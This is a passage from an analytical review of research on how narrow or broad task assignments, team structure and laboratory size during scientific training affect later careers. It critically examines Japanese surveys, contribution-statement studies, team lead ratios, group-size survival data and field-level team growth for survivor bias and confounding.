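But people who enjoy looking for new questions probably spend longer on it at every age, whatever their training. Time spent also doesn't measure responsibility, since a student could read about a problem for six months while the supervisor decides what to do about it. The finding would then support letting trainees take part in the search for a question, which is a weaker recommendation than letting them choose the question.

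Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama also received 270 replies from mid-career life scientists in 2018. The two studies probably describe the same people, in which case neither is an independent check on the other.

### Did the responsibility cause the promotions?

These studies compare people who happened to have different training, so their results have several possible explanations besides the training itself. A study that randomly assigned trainees to broad or narrow work would settle much of the question.

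One problem is memory. Respondents to the survey on rank had earned their doctorates between seven and 23 years earlier, and full professors may remember having more independence as trainees than they did. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama found a hint of this when respondents reported more autonomy in their own training than they now gave their students, a gap the researchers attributed to cognitive bias. Comparisons between respondents still hold if everyone exaggerates equally. But if people in senior posts exaggerate more, the survey would produce the pattern seen in the data, where upstream responsibility is linked with rank but not with originality, even if responsibility had no effect.

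Professors and students may also disagree about who decided what. In 2018 Wang and Shibayama asked former students to rate their own roles and got 160 replies. The correlation between the professor's rating and the student's was 0.17 for choosing the topic and 0.14 for writing, and there was no reliable correlation for hypotheses or planning. These correlations seem very low, though Wang and Shibayama call the agreement reasonable. Part of the gap arises because professors described their students in general, while each student described one case. Professors may also not know what each student did, because in Japan they often leave some or all of the supervision to junior professors, postdocs or even senior students, according to *Impact of Ph.D. training* (Shibayama and Kobayashi, 2017). When Wang and Shibayama used the students' ratings instead, the long-term interaction was still positive,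 but its standard error was twice the estimate. They suggest that the sample was too small.

Survivor bias could also distort the link with rank, in either direction. If narrow training drives out all but the most able, the narrowly trained people who remain would be unusually good, and the survey would understate the harm. But if freedom causes more students to fail, leaving only the best of them, the survey would overstate its benefits. Wang and Shibayama argue that the problem is smaller in Japan because most doctoral students there wanted academic careers. Even so, only 55% of the students in their sample were still in academia after ten years.

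The most serious objection is that supervisors may give abler students more responsibility. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama tried to address this by controlling for the papers each person published during the two-year master's program, before the doctoral project. People with more early papers did reach higher ranks, but controlling for those papers did not change the link between upstream responsibility and rank. That is somewhat reassuring, but a supervisor who has worked beside a student for two years knows much more about them than a count of papers shows. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama accept that ability they could not measure may have affected the result.

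Japanese students join laboratories early, which limits sorting between laboratories, but professors can still favor abler students within one. To keep their questionnaire short, Wang and Shibayama asked each professor for a single set of ratings covering all students. If a professor let one star student choose every question and told the other four exactly what to do, the analysis would give all five the same middling score. This shared score hides what the freedom did for the star, but it also prevents the star's talent from creating a false link between a student's freedom and that student's success.

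Wang and Shibayama offered other replies. They controlled for the rank of each student's undergraduate program. They also pointed out that if creative professors simply attracted creative students, the two should resemble each other from the start, but a clear resemblance appeared only after the students became faculty. And if supervisors gave better students more freedom, those students should also have published more papers, but autonomy did not reliably predict how many papers students published.

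These are reasonable arguments, though the last one relies on a null result from a small sample. The two surveys roughly agree on originality, since neither found that responsibility or autonomy led to more novel work in general. The 37% figure for promotion comes only from the survey that is more exposed to selection. Wang and Shibayama, whose design deals better with favored students, did not test whether autonomy predicted rank.

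### Supervisors repeat the training they had

Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama also asked each respondent about the graduate student they had supervised most recently. Supervisors who had major responsibility for setting their own doctoral subject were 27% more likely than those who had none to give their student the same responsibility. The figure was 26% for forming the hypothesis and 56% for performing experiments, although nearly all respondents had performed experiments as students.

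The same person rated both their own training and their student's, so someone who used the word "major" generously would create a link where none existed. But that habit should have affected all five functions, and the authors found no clear link for planning or writing. The results were also similar when the authors left out the 22 supervisors who had never moved from the laboratory where they trained, so staying in the same laboratory does not explain the link.

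Respondents who had used unconventional methods or worked in a niche as trainees were also more likely to run laboratories that did the same. Postdoctoral training mattered at least as much as doctoral training for these habits.

If supervisors do copy their own training, narrow work can affect more than one career. A trainee who never chose a research question may later run a laboratory where junior researchers don't choose theirs either. Early independence can be passed on in the same way. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama suggest that strong ties between masters and apprentices in Japan have preserved early independence in some laboratories and prevented it in others.

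The finding also weakens the objection about abler students. If supervisors hand out responsibility partly from habit, some trainees get more of it for reasons unrelated to their talent. Differences between fields explained at most 6% of the variation in who set the subject, and most of that came from medicine, so a lot depends on which supervisor a student has. Researchers could therefore compare trainees whose supervisors had broad training with those whose supervisors had narrow training. The comparison would be imperfect, because a supervisor from a famous laboratory may also pass on money, contacts and prestige.

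### Evidence from other countries

Japanese doctoral training is less unusual than people might assume. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama cite an international survey in which 60% of academics in Japan had chosen their own doctoral topic, compared with 64% in the United Kingdom, 85% in the United States and 65% worldwide. The share who had received intensive guidance from faculty was 60% in Japan, 23% in the United Kingdom and 70% in the United States.

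Funding differs more, because Japanese doctoral students often pay their own way and professors seldom hire them as assistants on a grant, according to Wang and Shibayama. Where a grant pays the student to deliver a particular result, a supervisor may be unable to offer the same freedom. Life scientists may also be a special case, since Wang and Shibayama expect the kind of work done in some other fields to lead to tighter control.

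The most similar large study outside Japan measures topics instead of tasks. *Research independence* (2024) used software to compare the abstracts of 42,630 French science and engineering theses with 295,596 abstracts of papers by the students' supervisors. It scored students as more "independent" the more their thesis differed from their supervisor's most similar paper. For example, one professor had published on the mechanics of inflatable tubes. A student who wrote about the buckling of pressurized tubes got a low score, and another who modeled the growth of sea life on offshore structures got a high one. The score can't show who thought of either topic.

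Students one standard deviation higher on this distance were one percentage point more likely to start an academic career, a small difference given that 49% of all the students started one. The quarter of students who stayed closest to their supervisors were at least three points less likely to do so than the others, among whom distance made no clear difference. An earlier version, *The impact of research independence on PhD students' careers*, had put the effect of one standard deviation at 2.1 points, so the estimate seems to depend on the details of the analysis.

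Among students who stayed in academia, those with more distant topics published more papers but got fewer citations per paper, and they were less likely to work abroad. The citation result fits Ding and colleagues' finding that new faculty in the United States did better when they stayed closer to their advisors' research. Independence was associated with better outcomes for French mathematicians and physicists who stayed in academia, but with worse ones for engineers and for people in medicine, biology and chemistry. That last group is the closest to the Japanese samples. Because outcomes differed by field, a single rule about how far trainees should move from their supervisors' topics is unlikely to suit every field.

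HSE University's *Do Thesis Topics Matter* (2026) deals more directly with who chooses the topic. It found that strong personal interest in the topic and a good fit with the supervisor's research mattered more than choosing the topic oneself, both for how much research doctoral students did and for how confident they felt about defending the thesis. A trainee who is given someone else's question may therefore do well for a while if they care about the answer. However, these outcomes were measured during the doctorate, while the Japanese studies cover what happens years later.

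None of these studies outside Japan asked trainees which functions they were responsible for and then followed their careers. A nearly suitable survey already exists in Japan. Shibayama and Kobayashi analyzed replies from 5,052 people in all disciplines who completed doctoral programs there in the 2012 academic year, including those who had left academia. The survey took place about a year and a half after they finished, when memories were fresh. It asked how often each person had received supervision and from whom, but not who chose the research question. A similar survey that also asked about the five functions and followed up with the same people ten years later would largely solve the problems of memory and survivor bias, but not the problem of abler students getting more responsibility.

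## Career records built from who did what on each paper

The Japanese surveys relied on memory and mostly missed people who had left academia. Published papers can help with both problems because many journals ask for a *contribution statement*, a short list of which authors did which jobs. The authors write it when the paper comes out, and it stays on record even if some of them later leave research.

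For the probe project, the statement might credit the supervisor with conceiving the study and writing the paper, and the trainee with performing the experiments and analyzing the data. With enough of these statements, researchers can work out each person's usual role at each career stage, then check how long that person kept publishing.

### Turning statements into profiles

In *Task specialization across research careers*, Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues (2020) started with 70,694 medical and life-science papers published in PLoS journals between 2006 and 2013. The papers' contribution statements covered five tasks: writing the paper, conceiving and designing the experiments, performing them, analyzing the data, and contributing materials or tools.

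These categories are rough. "Conceiving and designing" combines forming a hypothesis, which is upstream work, with planning an experiment, which the survey on rank counted as downstream. Authors also claim this task freely. On average, 48% of a paper's authors took credit for it, almost as many as the 51% for performing the experiments. Because a statement doesn't record how much anyone did, a trainee who suggested one extra comparison could get the same credit as the person who thought of the project. But the statements give some support for treating writing as upstream work, since writing and conceiving were much more strongly correlated than any other two tasks, at 0.71.

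Most people had contribution statements for only a few of their papers. To cover whole careers, Robinson-Garcia and colleagues trained a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another, to predict a person's tasks on a paper from seven facts. Four describe the paper (its type and its numbers of authors, institutions and countries), and three describe the person (their position in the author list, years since their first paper, and papers published per year). They then applied the model to 6,236,239 papers by 222,925 of the original authors.

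They divided each career into a junior stage (the first five years after the first paper), an early-career stage (years 5 to 15), a mid-career stage (years 15 to 30) and a late stage. For each stage, they took the median of a person's predicted probabilities for each task. Suppose someone published five papers in one stage, and their probabilities of having conceived them were 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. The median is 0.3, so the two papers this person probably conceived have little effect on the result.

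Finally, the researchers identified three extreme patterns of work and matched each person to the closest one. *Leaders* probably conceived and wrote most of their papers. *Specialized* researchers mostly performed experiments and analyzed data. *Supporting* researchers had low probabilities for nearly every task. The leader pattern did not appear among juniors, and the specialized pattern did not appear in the late career stage.

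### Most people who lasted had started out specialized

Of the 27,714 people who reached the late stage, 98% had been specialized as juniors, and 67% had been leaders in both the early-career and mid-career stages. The original statements, which don't rely on prediction, show a similar progression. Junior authors most often reported performing experiments and analyzing data, and senior authors did so less often. Starting with experiments and analysis therefore seems to be the normal path for people who later lead.

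In the whole sample, 87% of men and 84% of women had been specialized as juniors, which makes the 98% less striking. The figures imply that about 14% of specialized juniors reached the late stage, compared with less than 2% of supporting juniors. The difference is large, but neither group was leading.

Juniors classed as "specialized" also didn't necessarily have narrow task assignments. They were more likely than supporting juniors to have done each task, including conceiving the study and writing the paper, except for contributing materials. The juniors who lasted were therefore the more involved ones. Some may have run a test that a supervisor had already designed, while others may have designed the whole test themselves.

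The profiles differed much more after the junior stage:

| Share who reached the next stage | Leader | Specialized | Supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior to early-career | no such profile | 93% | 83% |
| Early-career to mid-career | 84% | 30% | 16% |
| Mid-career to late | 37% | 1% | 2% |

At face value, specialized work in the first five years did little harm, but most people still doing it in years 5 to 15 stopped publishing before year 15. That would fit the apprenticeship studies, in which the tailors moved on from hemming cuffs while some of the butchers stayed at the wrapping machine. People also tended to leave the leader profile and rarely entered it.

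In Leiden Madtrics' *The unintended consequences of task specialization in research careers*, the researchers argue that evaluations based on papers and citations undervalue specialized researchers, who score lower on both. This is closer to the credit explanation than to the practice one.

### The leader label partly measures success

Most of the profiles are predictions rather than records of what people did. The papers used to train the model amount to only about 1% of the papers in the career histories. For the rest, the model predicted people's tasks from the seven facts.

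Suppose two trainees are in their fourth year of publishing. Each publishes two papers a year and is the first author of a six-author paper from one university. One chose the question and designed the study, while the other received a finished probe and twelve datasets. The model would predict the same role for both, so it can't show what a narrow task assignment did to the second trainee.

Some of the seven facts are also signs of a successful career. In the life sciences, the head of the laboratory is usually listed as the last author. Early-career leaders were last authors on 32% of their papers, and specialized researchers on about 16%. But specialized researchers were first authors slightly more often, on 36% of their papers compared with 32%. Many early-career leaders probably already had their own laboratories, and it isn't surprising that people with laboratories went on publishing.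 The model also used papers per year, which hiring committees count.

When the researchers tested the model on PLoS papers it hadn't seen, it misclassified only 6% to 8% of the tasks. But a model that predicts contribution statements from seniority and output can be accurate and still be unable to separate someone's role from those two factors.

Other ways of identifying leaders have similar problems. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (2025) lists several, including author order, career age and academic rank. A study that identified leaders by rank could not test whether leading helps people reach a high rank.

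Gender could also explain part of the gap. In the early-career stage, 43% of men had the leader profile, compared with 27% of women. Women may leave research for reasons unrelated to their tasks, which would make specialized work look more harmful than it is. A reviewer asked whether gender or early specialization better predicted advancement, and Robinson-Garcia and colleagues replied that they would need a more suitable dataset to answer properly. They also removed the words "its effects" from the title after a reviewer objected that the analysis didn't show cause and effect.

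### Many careers in the sample could only go one way

Another problem is that the sample excludes anyone who stopped publishing before 2006, because everyone in it had published in a PLoS journal between 2006 and 2013. Someone who published a first paper in 1985 had to be still publishing at least 21 years later to be included, so a person who started that year and left in 1995 is missing. The publication data also stop in 2017, so recent entrants had no time to reach the later career stages.

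| Year of first paper | Could the person reach the mid-career stage? |
|---|---|
| 1980 to 1991 | Always, because any PLoS paper from 2006 onward came at least 15 years after the first paper |
| 1992 to 2002 | Yes, but some people did not |
| 2003 or later | Never, because the data end before year 15 |

Only the middle group can show whether a person's role was linked to staying, but the 84%, 30% and 16% appear to combine all three groups. This matters because the three profiles probably weren't equally common in each group. Papers have gained more authors over time, and people on papers with many authors tend to report fewer tasks, so the model would tend to label older researchers as leaders and recent ones as specialized or supporting.

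In *More Papers, Not More Output*, Leibel (2026) followed more than 200,000 early-career researchers at Western institutions in five fields of science, engineering and health. Recent entrants appeared on more papers than earlier ones but worked in much larger teams. After Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per person was flat or falling in every field.

The arithmetic is simple. If $N$ researchers produce $P$ papers with an average of $k$ authors each, the average researcher can list

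$$\frac{P \times k}{N}$$

papers. Ten people who write ten papers in pairs can each list two. If they write the same ten papers in groups of four, each can list four, although the group has produced nothing more. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues gave every author full credit for each paper, so their measure of output partly reflects when a person started.

Recent entrants also look more junior within the early-career stage. For someone who started in 2008, the data cover only years 5 to 9 of that stage, when people are less likely to conceive studies than in years 10 to 15. Such a person is therefore less likely to be labeled a leader, and could not have reached the next stage before the data end.

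These effects could produce a gap between leaders and everyone else even if a person's role made no difference to whether they stayed. Nobody knows how much of the gap they explain. A reviewer suggested checking whether the results changed over the years, which might have helped, but the researchers left that for later work. Only people who had published their first paper by 1987 could reach the late stage, so the 37%, 1% and 2% are even harder to interpret.

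A better analysis would include everyone who published a first paper in the same few years, even those who soon left, and use only the roles stated in their papers. Until someone does this, the study is better evidence about what juniors usually do than about what happens to those who keep doing it.

### Flat and hierarchical teams

Another approach is to compare teams. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, collected 89,575 contribution statements from *PNAS*, *Nature*, *Science* and *PLOS ONE*. They took the 25 most common activities and grouped those that the same authors tended to do together.

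The activities fall into three groups. Lead activities include conceiving, designing, supervising, interpreting and writing. Direct support includes collecting data, performing experiments and analyzing results, and indirect support includes providing materials, commenting and editing. This grouping is close to the distinction between upstream and downstream functions, except that it counts all design work as leading.

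A paper's *lead ratio* is the share of its authors who took part in lead activities:

$$L = \frac{\text{authors with a lead role}}{\text{all authors}}$$

If the probe project had five authors and only the supervisor and a postdoc led, its lead ratio would be 0.4, which is about average. If the trainee also helped interpret the odd score of 0.374, the ratio would rise to 0.6. Xu and colleagues call teams with a high ratio *flat* and teams with a low ratio *tall*, or hierarchical.

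They then trained a model to predict roles for 16,397,750 papers from 1950 to 2015, most of which had no contribution statements. When the model classified an author as a lead author, it was right 79% of the time, and it found 79% of the true lead authors. Its predicted lead ratios correlated at 0.66 with the real ones, so they accounted for a little under half of the variation between teams.

People in support roles published more on flat teams than on tall, hierarchical ones, while lead authors published less. Flat teams also produced more novel papers. Their papers received fewer citations than tall teams' papers in the first ten years, but more after twenty.

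To check these results, Xu and colleagues compared the same scientist on different teams. This is a strength because a person brings roughly the same talent to each team. *Supplementary Information for Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* describes the method, which also adjusts for field, team size, funding and team members' career ages. The lead ratio still predicted every outcome.

The size of these effects is harder to judge. Adding the lead ratio increased the variation the model explained by 167% for whether a paper developed existing ideas, 121% for early citations and 17% for novelty. These are relative increases, so even 167% could be small if the model explained very little before. Xu and colleagues report that the result most relevant here, on the output of people in support roles, was statistically significant, but they give no coefficient for it.

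"Output" in this study also means the number of papers a person published in the same year as the paper being analyzed. A trainee who spent a whole year running probes for a large project would probably publish fewer papers that year, and might still be leading a group ten years later. The study therefore links support roles to fewer papers in the same year, but it can't show that the work stunted anyone's growth.

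Comparing each scientist with themselves doesn't rule out every other explanation either. Someone who moves from a tall team to a flat one is also older, and may have moved from a doctorate to a faculty job. Lead authors in the contribution statements had longer careers, more citations and more papers, and the prediction model used this information. A team of well-established people could therefore look flat simply because its members had impressive records. Xu and colleagues accept that the cause of these patterns is unclear.

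Xu and colleagues also found that Nobel laureates were 42.4% more likely than scientists in general to have published their first paper with a flat team, one with a lead ratio above 0.5. They suggest that young scientists on such teams "think with" their mentors as well as acting for them, which is close to what the cognitive apprenticeship model recommends. However, flat teams used to be more common. The share of papers with a lead ratio below 0.5 rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. Many laureates started decades ago, so part of the difference may reflect when they began their careers. Talented students may also have been more likely to end up with supervisors who shared the leading.

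The finding about lead authors may explain why tall teams persist. If supervisors publish more when trainees only support them, they have a reason to keep assigning narrow tasks, as the supermarket managers did.

### Careers spent entirely in support

Many scientists never lead a paper. Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh (2018), in *Changing demographics of scientific careers*, followed people who published in astronomy, ecology and robotics over half a century. The share who spent their whole career as supporting authors rose from 25% in the 1960s to 60%. Over the same period, the time it took for half of those entering a field to leave it fell from 35 years to five.

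Some of the rise in supporting careers follows from arithmetic, so the rise alone doesn't show that science now gives more people narrow work and then discards them. Studies like this usually treat the first author as the paper's lead. As teams grow, more people share each paper, but most papers still have only one first author. Leibel's results suggest that the number of papers has not grown fast enough to make up for this. Shorter careers have a similar effect, because a person who leaves after two years has had little time to lead anything.

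Leaving is also hard to interpret. Milojević and colleagues counted scientists as entering a field when they first published in its main journals, according to The Scientist's *Scientists Don’t Stay for Long in Their Jobs Anymore*. The study measures how long people stay in a field rather than in research, so an astronomer who moved to machine learning could count as having left. Hanlon (2019) makes a broader objection in the title of a reply, *Scientists who leave research to pursue other careers in science are still scientists*.

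Milojević and colleagues also found that people who published more early on tended to stay in research longer, but neither early output, citations, nor the amount of early collaboration could reliably predict how long someone would stay. This makes it harder to dismiss narrow work as merely the sign of a weak researcher, at least where supervisors have little more than early papers to judge by.

### Who writes the ideas and who writes the methods

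Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, found that different authors tend to write different parts of a paper. Most of the studies so far treat writing as a single job and group it with choosing the question. Yang, Pei and Wu used LaTeX files, which are common in mathematics, physics and computer science. Authors who write in LaTeX often define their own shortcuts for symbols and phrases, called macros, and reuse them for years. If one of an author's old macros appears in a section of a new paper, that author probably worked on the section.

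Yang and colleagues traced 40 macros in a 2012 paper to an author named Lindner and eight to a coauthor named Huber, and estimated that Lindner had done five-sixths of the writing. Across 411,808 papers, first authors put more of their effort into technical sections such as methods and results, while last authors put more into the introduction and discussion, which cover why the question matters and what the answer means.

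First authors are often trainees and last authors are often supervisors, so this affects what it means to say a trainee "wrote the paper". The probe trainee could write four pages on datasets and thresholds and still have no say in what the project claims. A survey or contribution statement that records only who did the writing would credit that trainee with upstream work. The Japanese survey may have recorded some people with this more limited role as having major responsibility for writing.

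The method is least reliable for beginners. A student writing a first paper has no earlier macros to trace, and if they copy their supervisor's, the method may attribute the student's writing to the supervisor. Of the people the method identified as writers, 88% had said they were, but it missed 31% of those who said they had written something. Its correlation with the editing histories of two papers was only 0.50.

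Yang et al. worry that early-career scientists may find it harder to become independent if colleagues see them as a project's "muscle" and not its "brain". This is the credit explanation again, but they didn't follow anyone's career to test it.

Teams have recently begun to divide work more sharply. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) examined 117,211 *PLOS ONE* papers from 2018 to 2025. These papers use a newer 14-role scheme that separates having the idea from developing the method. The study grouped the roles into six broad tasks and compared each year with 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

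Before then, authors had been taking on a wider range of tasks, but afterwards the range narrowed. By 2025, the share of authors who took credit for ideas or methods was 2.6 percentage points lower than in 2022, and the share who took credit for writing was 2.7 points lower. For teams of ten, the first drop means one fewer person credited with ideas or methods for every four papers. The average author had done about 3.2 of the six tasks, and that number fell by 0.08. These changes are small, and they appeared only in teams that had not published before with exactly the same members.

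Bianchini and Coroama think language models let one person do work that used to need several. For example, a researcher can ask a model about an unfamiliar method instead of bringing a colleague into the discussion. But ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so Bianchini and Coroama had no unaffected group for comparison, and they didn't measure who used it. They also didn't separate junior authors from senior ones, so the people who dropped out of the discussion of ideas could have been trainees or professors.

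If they were mostly trainees, it could matter more than the small percentages suggest, because they would miss out on hearing experts argue about which problems to pursue. Bianchini and Coroama worry that early-career researchers will lose this experience as language models take over more of the intellectual work. Language models could also run the routine experiments and leave trainees more time to plan. Contribution statements can't show whether trainees are losing this experience or gaining time to plan.

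## Careers after large and small research groups

Contribution statements cover only people who publish, while academic family trees also list trainees who left research soon after their training. The trees show how many people each supervisor trained, but not what work each person did. That number could be an indirect clue to narrow task assignments, since a laboratory with twenty trainees can divide its work more finely than one with two.

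### Fewer trainees from large groups became supervisors

*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) covers 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. It combines a publication database with the Academic Family Tree, a website where volunteers record who trained whom. The study measured each trainee's group size by counting the people the same supervisor trained from five years before the trainee graduated to five years after. Because this total spans about ten years, fewer people would have been in the laboratory at any one time. Among each year's graduates, the study compared the quarter from the largest groups with the quarter from the smallest.

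A trainee "survived" if they trained at least one person of their own within 25 years. This is stricter than the usual definition, because someone who published for decades but never supervised anyone counts as a dropout. It is also a closer measure of who became a research lead. The researchers got similar results when they instead defined survival by publication records ten years after graduation.

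Trainees from large groups have stayed in academia less often than those from small groups in all three fields since at least the 1950s. Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* gives the preprint's figures for physics in 1990 as 61% of trainees from small groups staying and 33% of those from large ones.

The published version, *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups*, came out in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. The preprint's title had applied "thrive" to small groups instead. According to Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers*, the study covered 1.5 million scientists, and survival rates between the 1980s and 1995 were 38% to 48% lower for those trained in large groups. In the preprint, the gap was 30% to 40% in the 1990s. The physics figures fit the published range,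 since 33% is 46% lower than 61%. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen that worked on the study, reports that the pattern held at institutions of different prestige.

Researchers who trained in large groups were less likely to stay in academia, but in the preprint, those who stayed had more citations per year and more trainees of their own than those from small groups. The University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025) reports that they had more citations and publications in the published version too.

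### How ignoring the leavers reverses the comparison

Suppose 100 trainees start in small groups and 100 in large ones, and they survive at the 1990 physics rates. Suppose also that each survivor from a small group later trains four people and each from a large group trains six (I invented the four and the six).

| | Small groups | Large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees who start | 100 | 100 |
| Trainees who survive | 61 | 33 |
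| Average number trained, survivors only | 4 | 6 |
| Total number trained | 244 | 198 |
| Average number trained, everyone | 2.44 | 1.98 |

Small groups do better when leavers are included, although large groups appear 50% better when only survivors are counted. For large groups to do better with leavers included, their survivors would have to train at least $61/33 \approx 1.85$ times as many people as survivors from small groups.

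When Xing and colleagues included the leavers in their preprint's averages, people from small groups did better than people from large groups on both citations and number of trainees. The exception was chemistry, where people from large groups still trained more people.

Survivor bias can also make large groups seem to train better scientists when the training is identical. Suppose the two sets of 100 trainees are equally talented and the weakest leave first. If each set is ranked from 1 to 100, with 100 the best, the 33 survivors from large groups have ranks 68 to 100, which average 84. The 61 survivors from small groups have ranks 40 to 100, which average 70.

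The same sorting would also leave people from large groups overrepresented at the top of the profession. If the ten best trainees in each set all stay, large groups supply half of these twenty stars but only 35% of the survivors, so their share of the stars is 42% higher than we would expect from their share of the survivors. In the preprint's physics data, the equivalent figure for the most-cited scientists fell from 38% to 18% over the decades. Sorting alone could therefore explain the large groups' advantage at the top, though we can't tell from the data whether it does.

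Roberta Sinatra, one of the study's authors, had raised this problem before. She objected that a Northwestern University study of mentors left out protégés who never published or who left early, Chemistry World reported.

Large groups keep one advantage even when the leavers are included. Among people who graduated in chemistry and physics between 1990 and 1995, those from small groups were more likely to train at least one person, but those from large groups were more likely to train more than five. This could be because people copy the kind of laboratory they trained in, or because large groups are more common in well-funded specialties. In neuroscience, people from small groups were slightly more likely to reach any given number of trainees.

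### Attention, talent or missing names

Xing and colleagues think trainees in large groups are at a disadvantage because they compete for the supervisor's time. They found that trainees of more productive supervisors, who are presumably busier, were less likely to stay in academia. In large groups, the trainees who stayed had also written more papers with their supervisor during training than those who left, while in small groups there was no noticeable difference.

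Joint papers are a doubtful measure of a supervisor's attention, however. Supervisors probably write more papers with trainees who are already doing well, and trainees who lose interest early will write fewer papers with anyone. Too much joint work may also be a bad sign later on. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of *Exaptation*, found that scientists who collaborated heavily with their own mentors had less impact, while working with the mentors' other collaborators was linked to more. That study includes only scientists with at least 20 papers, so it also has survivor bias.

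More capable trainees might also choose different groups. To make the comparison fairer, the group-size study matched trainees on their supervisors' records and on their own papers, citations and coauthors in the first five years of their careers. Coming from a large group still predicted lower survival. But the study had no measure of trainees' ability before they joined. The early papers may also be a result of the group's training, in which case matching on them would hide part of the group's effect.

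I'd worry more about who is missing from the family tree.

 

Volunteers fill in the tree, and they are more likely to list someone who became a professor than someone who left academia. Suppose a supervisor trains ten people, four of whom later train others. If the tree lists all ten, the group has a survival rate of 40%. If it lists only those four and one other, the group appears to have five members and a survival rate of 80%. Incomplete records can therefore make small groups look better than they are. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that missing names could distort group size. They chose the three fields with the best coverage and controlled for supervisors' productivity and citations, but neither step adds the missing people to the data.

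In a different dataset, covering a cohort of Swedish doctoral graduates in science, engineering, mathematics and medicine, Broström found that those who trained alongside fewer doctoral students were more productive academically. This supports the case for small groups, but it is in some tension with the higher citations of people who trained in large groups and stayed in academia.

### When teams grow across a whole field

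In *The Rise of Teamwork and Career Prospects in Academic Science*, Andalón, de Fontenay and colleagues (2024) used the Survey of Doctorate Recipients rather than academic family trees. The survey follows a representative sample of people with American doctorates, whether or not they publish. Their sample graduated between 1969 and 2004, and the data run to 2013. The main analysis covers people who worked in academia at some point in their first six years after the doctorate.

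The study measures the average number of authors per paper in a person's field around the time they graduated, not the size of that person's own team. Across 217 fields, that average doubled from 1.8 in 1970 to 3.6 in 2004. The increase was about 0.5 authors in algebra, 4.2 in cancer biology and 7.3 in particle physics.

The researchers use the field's average team size partly because the survey doesn't record publications. They also argue that using a person's own team size would give the wrong answer. They compare academic careers to an exam graded on a curve. A student who studies more gets a better grade, but if everyone studies more, the average grade stays the same. Similarly, a scientist on a larger team may publish more and outcompete others, even if larger teams make things worse for that whole generation of scientists.

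| Outcome | Change for each extra author on the field's average paper |
|---|---|
| Getting a tenure-track or tenured post | 25% lower |
| Getting tenure (a permanent post) | 28% lower |
| Receiving federal research funding | 11% lower |
| Taking a job outside the field of the doctorate | 6% higher |
| Leaving academia | No clear change for men; about 6% higher for women than for men |

These percentages compare the rates at which people reach each outcome, among those who haven't reached it yet. For tenure, the ratio is 0.716 per extra author, so the average increase of 1.8 authors implies

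$$0.716^{1.8} \approx 0.55$$

or a rate about 45% lower. Andalón and colleagues say this is more than enough to explain the whole decline in tenure prospects over the period. The funding result is less independent than it looks, because they counted people as funded only if they also held a tenure-track or tenured post.

According to the study's abstract, junior scientists became more likely to leave academia, but the main model doesn't show a clear effect for men. A simpler model, without separate estimates for women and foreign-born scientists, estimates the increase at 3%. Larger teams therefore seem to have affected which posts people held much more than whether they stayed in academia. Among all the scientists surveyed, the share in academic jobs off the tenure track 10 to 12 years after the doctorate rose from 7.4% for 1970s graduates to 14.4% for later ones. Many of these people presumably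 kept doing research in someone else's laboratory.

### Whether committees can tell who did what

Andalón and colleagues favor the credit explanation. When a paper has many authors, a hiring or funding committee learns less about each of them, so it relies more on reputation, which junior scientists don't have yet. Author order may show who put in the most time, but not who had the key insight. The head of a very large laboratory may also know too little about each member to write an informative reference.

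A standard formula for judging someone from imperfect evidence shows how this could work:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{record} + (1-w) \times \text{expectation}, \qquad w = \frac{v}{v+n}$$

Here the expectation is what the committee assumes about people of that kind, $v$ is how much real ability varies between them, and $n$ is how much noise the record contains. If $v$ and $n$ are equal, the committee gives the record half the weight. If larger teams triple the noise, the weight falls to a quarter. A junior scientist whose record is two points above the expectation would get credit for one point in the first case and half a point in the second. An established scientist with decades of papers has a much less noisy record, so larger teams hurt them less.

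The researchers could test this explanation. If committees rely more on expectations when judging scientists from larger teams, bias in those expectations should do more damage. Larger teams should then be worse for women and foreign-born scientists, at least where committees are biased against them.

The results partly fit. Each extra author was associated with a further reduction of about 5% to 8% in tenure-track posts, tenure and funding for foreign-born scientists. For women, the further reduction was about 5.5% in tenure-track posts and funding, with no clear further reduction in tenure.

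People were 7.8 percentage points less likely to start on the tenure track when their field's average paper had one more author. After the model controlled for their first job, the reduction in tenure-track posts shrank from 25% to 12%, and the reduction in funding disappeared. Much of the damage therefore appears when people look for their first job, when hiring committees have the least evidence about them.

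But nobody measured how well the committees could tell who had done what, and the practice explanation predicts much the same thing. If larger teams give trainees narrower work, fewer graduates will know how to lead, and universities will be right not to hire the rest as leads.

A shortage of professorships might also explain the results. If each professor trains more people and the number of professorships stays the same, a smaller share of trainees can become professors, even if they are well trained and have clear records. Andalón and colleagues reply that American universities hire most of their faculty from a small group of universities. That doesn't seem to address the shortage, since a field with large teams could still train more people per professorship than a field with small teams.

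The same problem affects the comparison between fields. The model adjusts for graduation year and for seven broad fields, such as physical science, but not for the 217 narrower ones. It therefore partly compares particle physicists with geologists who graduated in the same year. If particle physics has always had fewer posts per graduate, the effect of that shortage could be mistaken for an effect of its large teams.

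Andalón and colleagues checked two other explanations. American universities could no longer force professors to retire after 1994, which might have left fewer openings, but the link between team size and career prospects was stronger before that year than after it. They also found that when the budget of the National Institutes of Health doubled between 1998 and 2003, teams in basic biomedical fields grew by about half an author relative to teams in other sciences, so at least some of the extra money seems to have gone into larger teams. In *Larger teams in academic research worsen career prospects, study finds* (2024), coauthor Donna Ginther suggests funding more and smaller groups instead.

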